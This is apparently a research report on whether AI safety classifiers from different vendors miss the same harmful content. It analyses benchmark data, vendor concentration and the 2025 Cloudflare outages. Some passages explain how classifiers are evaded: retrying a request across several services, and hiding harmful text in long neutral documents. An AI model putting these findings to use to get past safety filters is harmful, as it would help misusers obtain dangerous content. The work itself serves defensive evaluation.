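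*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit of independent failures remains in practice. Twelve language models solved 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the solutions came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but their failures were still far from independent. The experiments tested programs that compute an exact answer, so the numbers don't carry over to safety classifiers, but there is no obvious reason why hard inputs wouldn't also cause different classifiers to fail together.

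Deliberately using different methods may reduce shared misses more than using separate teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this case. Each method has its own set of hard inputs, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. If, in the example above, the hard tenth were slang for one type of classifier and very long documents for the other, only 0.09% of harmful messages would get past both, compared with 0.25% under independence. But according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance is likely not to be negative in practice, with Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case.

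All of this assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas people who want harmful output choose what they send. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that some basic insights from reliability modelling still apply to security. But if misusers sent only hard messages, each classifier in the original example would miss 41% and both would miss 17%, ten times as many as before. The error correlation would fall to zero, because all the messages would be equally hard. A correlation measured on a benchmark depends on that benchmark's mix of messages, so it may be a poor guide when a determined misuser chooses the messages.

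### How much do shared parts add?

Shared data or a shared base model can make classifiers' failures overlap more than hard inputs alone would. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenization and measure it by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the product of the systems' individual failure rates. Independent failures would give a value of 1. The two classifiers that each miss 5% would score about 6.7 at *ρ* = 0.3 and 20 at *ρ* = 1.

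This ratio can be misleading when classifiers differ in accuracy. If both miss rates fell from 5% to 1% with *ρ* still at 0.3, the ratio would rise from 6.7 to about 31, even though the share of harmful messages getting through would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. A regulator who tracked only the ratio would wrongly conclude that the market had become less safe.

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict outcomes such as credit risk, employment and health insurance. In one condition all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each learned from its own sample of the same population. The models that shared a sample generally had more failures in common. Differences in accuracy don't explain this, because the error rates were almost identical in the two conditions. In some runs, however, separate samples produced as much overlap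 or more. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed much of it.

When Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the systems trained from scratch overlapped more than those built on the same base model, which the researchers had expected to overlap the most. This is possibly because the systems trained from scratch were trained only on the celebrity photographs and so all learned the same quirks. In the language experiments, leaving the base model unchanged and adding a simple classifier on top produced the most overlap. But retraining the whole model produced about as much overlap as a method that left 99.92% of it unchanged.

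The systems in each of these experiments did different tasks, so two safety classifiers doing the same job might miss more of the same messages. Still, counting the parts two classifiers share is a poor substitute for checking which messages they both miss. This also limits what we can conclude from the concentration figures for base models.

### One vendor or four

Sharing a classifier affects how many deployers in a market fail at the same time. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance each year of a serious defect, independently of other vendors, and that a defect hits every deployer using that vendor's classifier. One market has 100 deployers on a single vendor, while another has 25 on each of four vendors.

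| Deployers hit in a year | One vendor | Four vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 92.2% |
| 25 | – | 7.5% |
| 50 | – | 0.23% |
| 75 | – | 0.003% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.00002% |

An average of two deployers fail each year in both markets. With one vendor, all deployers fail together about once in 50 years. With four vendors, a failure occurs about once in 13 years but almost always affects only 25 deployers.

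Spreading deployers across four vendors instead of one reduces the average yearly harm if harm grows faster than the number of deployers hit. If harm grows with the square of that number, for example, the average is 200 units with one vendor and 53 with four. If harm is proportional to the number, the average is the same in both markets. If harm grows more slowly than the number, spreading deployers out increases the average. When harm equals the square root of the number hit, the four-vendor market does about twice as much harm as the single-vendor market.

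Real harms probably include both kinds. If a quarter of all products stop working properly, users can move to the others and incident responders may be able to keep up, but neither may be true if every product fails on the same day. But if one leak of dangerous information does most of the damage, 99 further leaks of the same information add little, so the total harm depends mainly on how often at least one leak happens.

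The example assumes that all vendors are equally reliable, but a large vendor might be able to afford better testing than four small ones. If harm is proportional to the number of deployers hit, the four-vendor market does more harm once its vendors' defect rate exceeds 2%. If harm grows with the square of that number, the four-vendor market does less harm until the rate reaches 6.7%. So splitting the market can reduce harm even when the smaller vendors are considerably less reliable, but only if large failures are disproportionately bad.

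The benefit of having four vendors also depends on whether they fail independently. If half of each vendor's 2% risk came from a base model that all four use, there would still be about a 1% chance each year that all 100 deployers fail together, which is half the risk with a single vendor. With independent vendors, that risk would be close to zero.

A vendor's market share may also affect how likely its classifier is to fail. A weakness in a shared classifier exposes everyone who uses it, so attackers have more to gain from studying the most popular one. But the largest vendor may also have more honest testers and more money for fixes, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

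### When one miss is enough

So far we have assumed that each user stays with one deployer. Suppose instead that a misuser can reach four services, sends the same request once to each, and needs only one answer. Each service answers anything its classifier lets through, and nobody bans the misuser between attempts. If all four services use the same classifier with a 5% miss rate, a harmful request has a 5% chance of succeeding. If they use four classifiers that each miss 5% independently, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Using different classifiers therefore makes this kind of misuse almost four times as likely to succeed.

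Sharing a classifier can also hurt users whose harmless requests are wrongly blocked. If all four services share a classifier with a 2% false alarm rate, 2% of harmless requests fail everywhere. If they use four independent classifiers with the same rate, only about one in six million harmless requests (0.02⁴) fails everywhere, provided that the user is willing and able to try all four services.

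Both results follow from these assumptions, not from measurements, and real classifiers aren't independent. The last column below allows for hard inputs. It uses the earlier mix of easy and hard harmful messages, and assumes a false alarm rate of 21% for one in 20 harmless messages and 1% for the rest, which again averages 2%.

| | One shared classifier | Four independent classifiers | Four classifiers, some inputs hard |
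|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed somewhere | 5% | 18.5% | 12.3% |
| Harmless requests blocked everywhere | 2% | 0.00002% | 0.01% |

A persistent user fails only if every service blocks the request, so a diverse market is more permissive toward everyone who tries several services. Hard inputs reduce both effects. Among a million persistent users, 1,000 of whom make harmful requests, switching from one shared classifier to the arrangement in the last column would let 73 more harmful requests succeed, along with about 19,900 more harmless ones. As with the threshold, whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is.

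The one-miss argument applies to misuse that needs to succeed only once, such as a request for dangerous instructions. It applies much less to harassment, because each further product that lets abuse through adds to the harm. The total harm then depends on the average miss rate, which is 5% in either market. The argument also fails if an equally capable product has no filter, because the misuser would use that one. It matters most when only a few products can give the harmful help and all of them have filters.

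This objection applies to diversity across the market, but diversity within a deployment has the opposite effect. If every service ran all four classifiers and blocked any request that one of them flagged, a harmful request would have to get past all four on every service. But if the classifiers' false alarms were independent, each service would block 7.8% of harmless requests, and users could not avoid this by switching services.

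### When each deployer's best choice is worse for everyone

Deployers choosing for themselves may all pick the same vendor even when spreading out would be safer. Suppose one vendor has a 2% yearly chance of a serious defect and three others have 4%. Each of 100 deployers minimizes its own risk by choosing the 2% vendor, so they all do. If harm is the square of the number of deployers hit, the average yearly harm is 200 units. Putting 25 deployers on each vendor would reduce it to about 97, even though the average number hit each year would rise from 2 to 3.5.

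Kleinberg and Raghavan found a similar conflict in hiring that can arise without a sudden defect. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, but if both use their own recruiters, the second firm gets a new assessment and its top choice is often still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has to hire two people and can either take the top two names from one meeting or hire the first and meet again to choose the second. The second meeting can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the first.

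They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better if neither used it. One condition is that when two separate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

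The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another example, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. An algorithm that is accurate enough improves the total even when it is shared.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm chooses for itself, the total value is still at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result requires that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and that no candidate has a negative value. They call the result "rather reassuring", although losing half the value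 would still be a lot.

The limit that keeps the total to at least half of the best achievable probably doesn't carry over to safety classifiers. Letting a harmful message through is more like hiring somebody who does more damage than good. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases with such candidates in which sharing an algorithm turned a positive total into a negative one, so the limit can't hold there.

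Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied markets with many firms, in which applicants also have preferences about where they work. Separate evaluations served firms far better there than in the two-firm model. As the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm judges them poorly. Adding firms brings no improvement when they share an evaluation. Separate evaluations work this well only if extreme errors are rare. In follow-up work, Peng and Garg found that if very large errors are common enough, separate evaluations can fill the jobs at random.

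Applicants, however, were better off on average with the shared evaluation, because more of them got their first choice. Because the number of jobs was fixed, the number of people rejected everywhere was the same in both markets. But a strong applicant was more likely to be among them under the shared evaluation.

These hiring results depend on scarcity, because a firm that hires someone makes that person unavailable to other firms. Letting a message through takes nothing away from other deployers, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's mechanism doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers. But the choice that is best for each deployer can still conflict with the one that is best for all of them.

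Scarcity also explains why separate evaluations work well in Peng and Garg's model but badly against a persistent misuser. An applicant with many separate evaluations, like the misuser, has many chances to get a lucky one. But the number of jobs is fixed, so the firms' cutoff rises until only that many applicants are hired. No quota limits how many messages may pass a safety classifier, so four deployers would have to tighten their thresholds on purpose. To bring the misuser's 18.5% chance back down to 5%, each deployer would have to cut its miss rate from 5% to about 1.3%, and would block more harmless messages as a result.

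## Do classifiers from different makers miss the same things?

There are few direct measurements of shared errors among safety classifiers, but they suggest that classifiers from different companies overlap a good deal in what they wrongly flag and what they miss.

### How often three classifiers agree

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three classifiers of similar size on about 308,000 English sentences from web pages. The classifiers were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which is built on a Mistral model. The researchers looked for sentences that mention gender or region of origin because they wanted to know whether such systems treat mentions of some groups more harshly than others.

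They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which two classifiers give the same verdict, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance given how often each one flags, then:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two classifiers each flag 10% of sentences. If they flagged at random, they would agree on 82%, mostly because both would let the sentence pass. If they agree on 93%, kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.93 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.61.

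MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which have different makers and base models, agreed most, with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed much less with either of them, with a kappa of 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Stranisci and colleagues attribute this difference to Llama Guard's list of harms, which comes from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that had passed four older filters, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way a text represents people.

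Kappa measures how much two classifiers' verdicts agree, whether or not those verdicts are correct. Two perfect classifiers would have a kappa of 1, but so would two that missed the same half of all harmful messages and agreed on everything else. If one of the second pair also started flagging privacy violations, kappa would fall, but both would still miss the same threats. Llama Guard's low agreement with Qwen3Guard therefore doesn't mean that it would catch what Qwen3Guard misses.

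The audit gives better evidence of shared false alarms, because all three classifiers flagged some groups more often than others:

| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| Women | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Cisgender people | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Transgender people | 38% | 48% | 68% |

The rates are high because at least one of the older filters had already flagged these sentences. The gap was largest for mentions of Central America, of which the three classifiers flagged 96%, 66% and 99%. However, a simple list of sexual words caught 99% of the same sentences, so many of them probably came from sexual content. The list also flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect what web pages say about these groups, not how the classifiers are affected by a mention of them.

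Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of what the classifiers flagged. For example, all three classifiers flagged a partisan complaint about immigration and voter registration that an annotator would have kept as a political viewpoint. The 91% isn't a false alarm rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students were deciding whether to remove text from a model's training data, not whether a chatbot should block it. The students also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46.

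### Shared misses in labelled tests

Counting shared misses requires messages that people have already labelled as harmful. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) gave 24 systems the same 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They left out borderline cases, and two of the three researchers approved every prompt. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that six of the systems missed, overall and in five of the 11 categories.

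| | All | Hate speech | Manipulation | Privacy | Cyberattacks | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 5% | 15% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 7% | 17% | 6% | 7% | 2% | 19% |
| Lakera Guard | 10% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 8% | 9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 26% | 24% | 62% | 54% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 58% | 50% | 31% | 14% | 36% |
| Azure's text filter (one run) | 47% | 10% | 74% | 87% | 93% | 10% |

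Some blind spots are specific to one system. Azure's filter missed nearly all the cyberattack prompts, and any of the other five would have caught most of them. Llama Guard 4 did badly on hate speech, which Azure's filter handled well.

Other weaknesses overlap. OpenAI's service missed 62% of the manipulation prompts and Azure's filter missed 74%. Since these add up to 136%, at least 36% must have got past both. Applying the same reasoning to each category shows that between 10% and 22% of all the harmful prompts got past both services. If their misses were independent within each category, the figure would be about 15%. A deployer that added Azure's filter to OpenAI's would have cut its misses on this test from 26% to between 10% and 22%.

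These limits are too wide to be of much use for accurate classifiers. Qwen3Guard missed 56 of the 1,100 prompts and IBM's Granite Guardian missed 76, so they could have shared anywhere from zero to about 55 misses. A significance test that Waibl and colleagues ran on the leading systems narrows the range. McNemar's test uses only the prompts that exactly one of two systems missed. After correction for running ten such tests, the 20-miss gap between these two classifiers is significant only if there were no more than about 50 of these prompts. Their number equals 56 + 76 minus twice the number of shared misses. Since the gap was significant, the two classifiers must have shared at least 41 misses.

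If the test counted each prompt once, IBM's classifier caught at most 15 of the 56 harmful prompts that Alibaba's missed, so both missed at least 41. Independent errors would have produced about four shared misses. The error correlation between the two classifiers is therefore at least 0.6, twice the 0.3 assumed in the earlier examples. These figures are inferred from a test result and cover only one pair of classifiers, but they are the clearest sign so far that two good classifiers from unrelated companies can fail on mostly the same prompts.

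A model less similar to Qwen3Guard might complement it better than Granite Guardian does. A small general-purpose model from Mistral, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 78 prompts, slightly more than Granite Guardian. Its gap with Qwen3Guard was not significant, and by the same arithmetic the two shared fewer than 40 misses. The Mistral model would therefore have caught more of Qwen3Guard's misses than Granite Guardian did, but it also wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts, compared with Granite Guardian's 0.3%.

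Some shared misses may be errors in the benchmark rather than in the classifiers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) examined 3,107 errors by its own classifier and found that 19% were mistakes in the benchmark's labels and 18% were disagreements over policy. Mislabelled items matter more for shared misses than for ordinary miss rates, because every good classifier will "miss" a harmless message labelled harmful. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful messages independently. If 1% of the messages labelled harmful are harmless and both classifiers let them through, the measured joint miss rate rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. Waibl and colleagues checked their prompts with some care, but a few bad labels could account for several of the 41.

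*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial hate speech detection services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Perspective API. All five missed more on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implied hate speech, than on a set of longer, explicit comments. *Safety-Flag* (2026) quotes one ToxiGen statement, "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which is hateful but contains no slur. Microsoft's service missed 64% of the hateful ToxiGen statements and Perspective missed 75%, so at least 39% must have got past both. The tests date from 2024, and the services may have improved since.

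### Evidence from language models that judge text

Many newer safety classifiers are language models adapted to the task, so research on errors shared among language models is also relevant. That research covers far more models, but the tasks are different.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces the number of false claims that both accept. They used five datasets and 15 openly available models from five families. To determine whether a model treated a claim as true, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They used mass-mean probes, which compare the activity with the averages for true and false claims, and logistic regression probes.

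| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both kinds of probe, but joint acceptance of false claims fell by only about one percentage point with mass-mean probes and did not fall with logistic ones. Two of the families contained a single model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Because they could appear only in mixed pairs, they made mixing look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the logistic figure was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs.

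The benefit was so small because about half of the joint errors came from one term in the joint-error formula, the product of the two error rates, which doesn't depend on correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, at the original correlation, reduces it to 6.8%. The joint rate also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so knowing that two models come from different families is a poor guide to how well they work together.

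When models rarely err, accuracy matters less relative to correlation. If two classifiers each miss 5%, the same drop in correlation lowers their joint miss rate from about 2.0% to 1.5%. Cutting both miss rates by a quarter instead, to 3.75%, lowers it to 1.4%, which is only slightly better. For good safety classifiers, choosing a less similar partner could therefore help more than Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest. Their study also used factual claims, some of them common misconceptions, and models may share misconceptions about facts more or less often than they miss the same harmful content.

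*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines what predicts shared errors. It uses data from two public leaderboards, with 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the first and 349 models answering about 12,000 on the second. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

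Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, so an outsider might wrongly have assumed that their errors were independent.

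The percentages don't carry over to safety classifiers, because two yes-or-no classifiers that are both wrong about an input always give the same answer. The link with accuracy could still matter. As developers remove the mistakes peculiar to their own classifier, the remaining misses may increasingly be ones that every classifier makes. Each classifier would miss less overall, but a second classifier would catch a smaller share of what the first missed.

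Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas almost everyone would have got one if the rankings had been random. Some of the overlap in rejections is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But the result suggests that when one classifier flags a user's harmless request, having many other vendors to try could help less than it would if their classifiers made mistakes independently.

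### How many independent opinions are in a panel of nine?

A deployer might use many classifiers at once to avoid shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this idea with nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

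Kohli calculated an effective number of independent judges from the number of judges, *k*, and the average error correlation between pairs, *φ*:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges with an average correlation (*φ*) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

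All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges also tended to err in the same direction, and in about half of these cases they saw a contradiction where most people did not. A shared bias like this would be especially harmful in safety classifiers, because a vote among them can't correct it.

The finding is less discouraging for a deployer that blocks whatever any classifier flags. The effective number describes how much a vote or an average gains from more judges, but for this stricter rule the relevant number is the share of items that every judge gets wrong. That share was 5.1%, while the best judge alone got 28% wrong, so at least one other judge was right on most of the items the best judge got wrong. The rule would also have combined the false alarms of all the judges. The task was unusually hard, because Kohli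 chose a third of the items from those that divided people most, and on such items a model's "error" can be a reasonable reading.

Panels like this can also affect classifiers through their training data. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier built on its developers' own language model, so it shares no base model with its competitors. But the developers trained it partly on 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models. If jurors make the same mistakes, and other vendors use similar juries, the classifiers could share blind spots that comparing base models would not reveal.

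### Long texts

Most classifiers miss more harmful content when the text is longer, though to very different degrees. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia passages and varied the total length. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the harmful texts at 256 words and 25% at 32,768 words. The table gives miss rates for six of them.

| | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
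|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 16% | 19% | 31% |
| PolyGuard | 8% | 13% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 12% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 74% | 86% |
| WildGuard | 14% | 86% | 99.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9-billion-parameter version | 59% | 93% | 100% |

WildGuard looks about as good as Qwen3Guard on short texts, but it fails almost completely on a text of 4,096 words. A deployer that chose between them on an ordinary benchmark would have no warning of this. At the longest length tested, WildGuard also gave about 40% of its answers in a format that software could not read as a verdict. The outcome in a real product would then depend on whether it allows or blocks text when it cannot read the verdict.

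Detection seems to fall mainly because the surrounding text dilutes the harmful passage. When Chen and colleagues filled the same length with repeated copies of the harmful text, average detection fell only from 85% to 68%. They also measured attention inside six of the classifiers, and in each one the attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the surrounding text grew. Classifiers from different makers therefore share a weakness to long inputs, and it has the same mechanism.

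A second classifier is only a partial remedy. On the longest texts, PolyGuard missed 50% of the harmful ones and Qwen3Guard missed 67%, so at least 16% got past both. A deployer can address the dilution itself by splitting a long text into pieces and checking each piece separately with the classifier it already has.

### Other languages and cultures

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 models, all but one of them downloadable, and four commercial moderation services in English and seven languages of Southeast Asia. They scored each one by the area under its precision–recall curve, which measures how well it ranks harmful content above harmless content across all thresholds. On general prompts, scores were on average 5.7 points out of 100 lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. The commercial services all lost ground:

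| | English | Southeast Asian languages | Culture-specific requests, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88 | 78 | 46 |
| Lakera Guard | 82 | 73 | 30 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80 | 75 | 38 |
| Google's Model Armor | 79 | 73 | 40 |

Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages for the classifiers, but scores dropped much more on requests for content that breaks local norms, such as an article encouraging something that is taboo in a particular country. Those scores were low even when the request was in English. The classifiers had little difficulty with requests that merely mentioned a local festival or landmark, so they seem to lack knowledge of what people in the region consider harmful.

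The size of that drop is hard to interpret. The culture-specific set contained more "sensitive" requests, on which annotators had no clear majority, and Tasawong and colleagues counted these as safe when scoring prompts. This left a smaller share of harmful requests, which lowers this kind of score even if the classifier is just as good. Low scores for every service also don't prove that they all miss the same requests, although a shared lack of regional training data would make this likely.

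In one experiment, researchers told three general-purpose models to consider the norms of the country in question. The instruction raised the score of a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points on culture-specific prompts in the region's languages, but GPT-4o and a Llama model did slightly worse with it. This suggests that for a deployer in Thailand or Indonesia, a second classifier trained on regional text could well add more than another from a large American or Chinese company.

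### A test that would settle the question

No published study appears to count how often commercial safety classifiers miss the same harmful messages. Such a test would need about 10,000 harmful messages, enough to measure a joint miss rate of 1% with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a similar number of harmless ones. The messages should be new, because vendors may have trained on the public datasets, and they should cover different languages, lengths and kinds of harm in known proportions. Several people should label each message under one written policy. They should also mark messages that fall outside what a vendor says its classifier covers, because if a classifier was never meant to detect cyberattacks, its failure to catch them is at least partly due to the vendor's policy.

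The testers would then send every message to every classifier within a few days, before vendors could change much. They should record the verdicts at the default settings, which many deployers use, and again with the thresholds adjusted so that each classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless messages. Otherwise a classifier that flags very little will seem to share every other classifier's misses. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raised its miss rate on Waibl and colleagues' harmful prompts from 5% to 18%.

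The most useful result for each pair would be the share of one classifier's misses that the other catches. The testers should also compare pairs that share a base model or training data with equally accurate pairs that do not. If the related pairs have many more misses in common, shared components cause much of the overlap. If the unrelated pairs overlap almost as much, most of the overlap probably comes from messages that are hard to classify.

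This would not be especially difficult. The *Lost in Moderation* audit sent more than five million queries to its five services. Waibl and colleagues ran the same prompts through all 24 of their systems, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Lakera. A first estimate should therefore take little more than a new calculation on the verdicts they already have.

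## What happens when a shared classifier goes down, changes or is withdrawn?

Deployers that share a classifier can fail together even if its verdicts are accurate, because the service can break or the vendor can change or withdraw the model. The best-documented breakdown involved a Cloudflare classifier that detects bots rather than harmful content. In November 2025, a faulty data file for that classifier made many Cloudflare customers' websites unreachable.

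### How one data file took down a network

Cloudflare's bot classifier is a machine-learning model that scores every request crossing the company's network on whether it looks automated. Customers use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model depends on a "feature file" that lists the traits it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so the classifier can keep up with new bots.

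According to the post-mortem that Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, it began with a routine change at 11:05 UTC on November 18, when engineers changed a database's permissions to get finer control over access. The query that builds the feature file requested a table's columns without specifying which database to look in. After the change, it also returned the underlying copies of those columns, so it listed features more than once.

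The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, but these numbers imply that it more than tripled.) The software that reads the file had set aside memory for at most 200 features and had no way to handle more, so it crashed. Visitors to customers' sites started getting error pages at 11:28.

The engineers were updating the database in stages, so at first some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made the team suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, coincidentally went down at the same time. The team stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and had replaced the bad file with an older version by 14:30. Most traffic then flowed normally, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis*,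 based on monitoring from outside the network, supports this account.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. Both versions received the bad file. The new proxy returned errors for all traffic that depended on the bot classifier. The old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as automated, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

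The old proxy's failure, returning zeros instead of errors, could be the more dangerous kind in a safety classifier. A zero from Cloudflare counts against the visitor, but on a scale such as OpenAI's, where higher scores mean more harm, a zero means that the content is harmless. A classifier stuck at zero would let every message through, and the deployer would find this harder to notice than an error message because the results would look normal.

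The fault also spread to products that had little to do with bots. Cloudflare Access, which checks who may log in to a company's internal applications, rejected most new logins. The email filter kept delivering messages but lost one source of data on the reputation of senders' addresses, so it caught spam less accurately. Customers had trouble logging in to the dashboard where they could have changed their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare tool that had stopped working. A deployer that plans to switch off a broken safety classifier should therefore check that the switch doesn't depend on the same vendor.

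### The December outage and the remedies

Less than three weeks later, on December 5, Cloudflare went down again for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually rolling out a change that let Cloudflare's filter inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off through a separate system that updates every machine within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for years.

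The new proxy did not have this bug, because Cloudflare had rewritten the code in a programming language that prevents this type of error. In November, the old proxy had failed less severely than the new one, and engineers had moved some services back to an older version to reduce the damage. Running both proxies gave Cloudflare some unplanned diversity for a few weeks, and a different one did better in each outage. But the November fault reached both proxies through the feature file they shared.

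Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a plan to release settings and data files in stages, as the company already did with new software. New software went first to Cloudflare's own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic return to the old version if something went wrong. Settings and data files had skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond to attacks quickly.

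Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that this work was complete. If its systems cannot read a new file for the bot classifier, they now keep using the old one, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, traffic passes without a score. Cloudflare has also started running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and changes go to free customers first. Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on February 20, to a change made under the resilience programme to automate a risky manual step.

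Vendors of safety classifiers could adopt the same remedies, but releasing changes in stages would delay fixes for them too. If a vendor finds a wording that gets past its classifier and releases a fix in four stages a day apart, the last group of deployers stays exposed for three extra days. A vendor can shorten the stages for an urgent fix, but urgent changes leave the least time for testing. Both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages involved systems built to respond quickly to attackers, and a hurried update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. Vendors also have to decide which customers get a change first, and the users of free customers' products may need protection just as much as those of paying customers.

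### Should a product fail open or closed?

When a website's bot filter goes down, letting traffic through unscored is usually the right choice, since a few hours of unwanted bots generally cost a business less than a few hours offline. Whether to do the same when a safety classifier goes down depends on how bad and how common the harm it screens for is.

Let *b* be the share of messages that are harmful, *H* the damage from letting one harmful message through, and *C* the cost of blocking one harmless message. During an outage, failing open costs *bH* per message on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *b*)*C*. Failing closed is therefore better when:

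*H*/*C* > (1 − *b*)/*b*

In the earlier example, where 0.1% of messages are harmful, the right-hand side is 999, so failing closed makes sense only if letting a harmful message through is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is probably true of usable instructions for making a nerve agent but clearly not of insults. The language model may also refuse a harmful request that the classifier never checked, which reduces the average damage *H* and makes failing open more acceptable.

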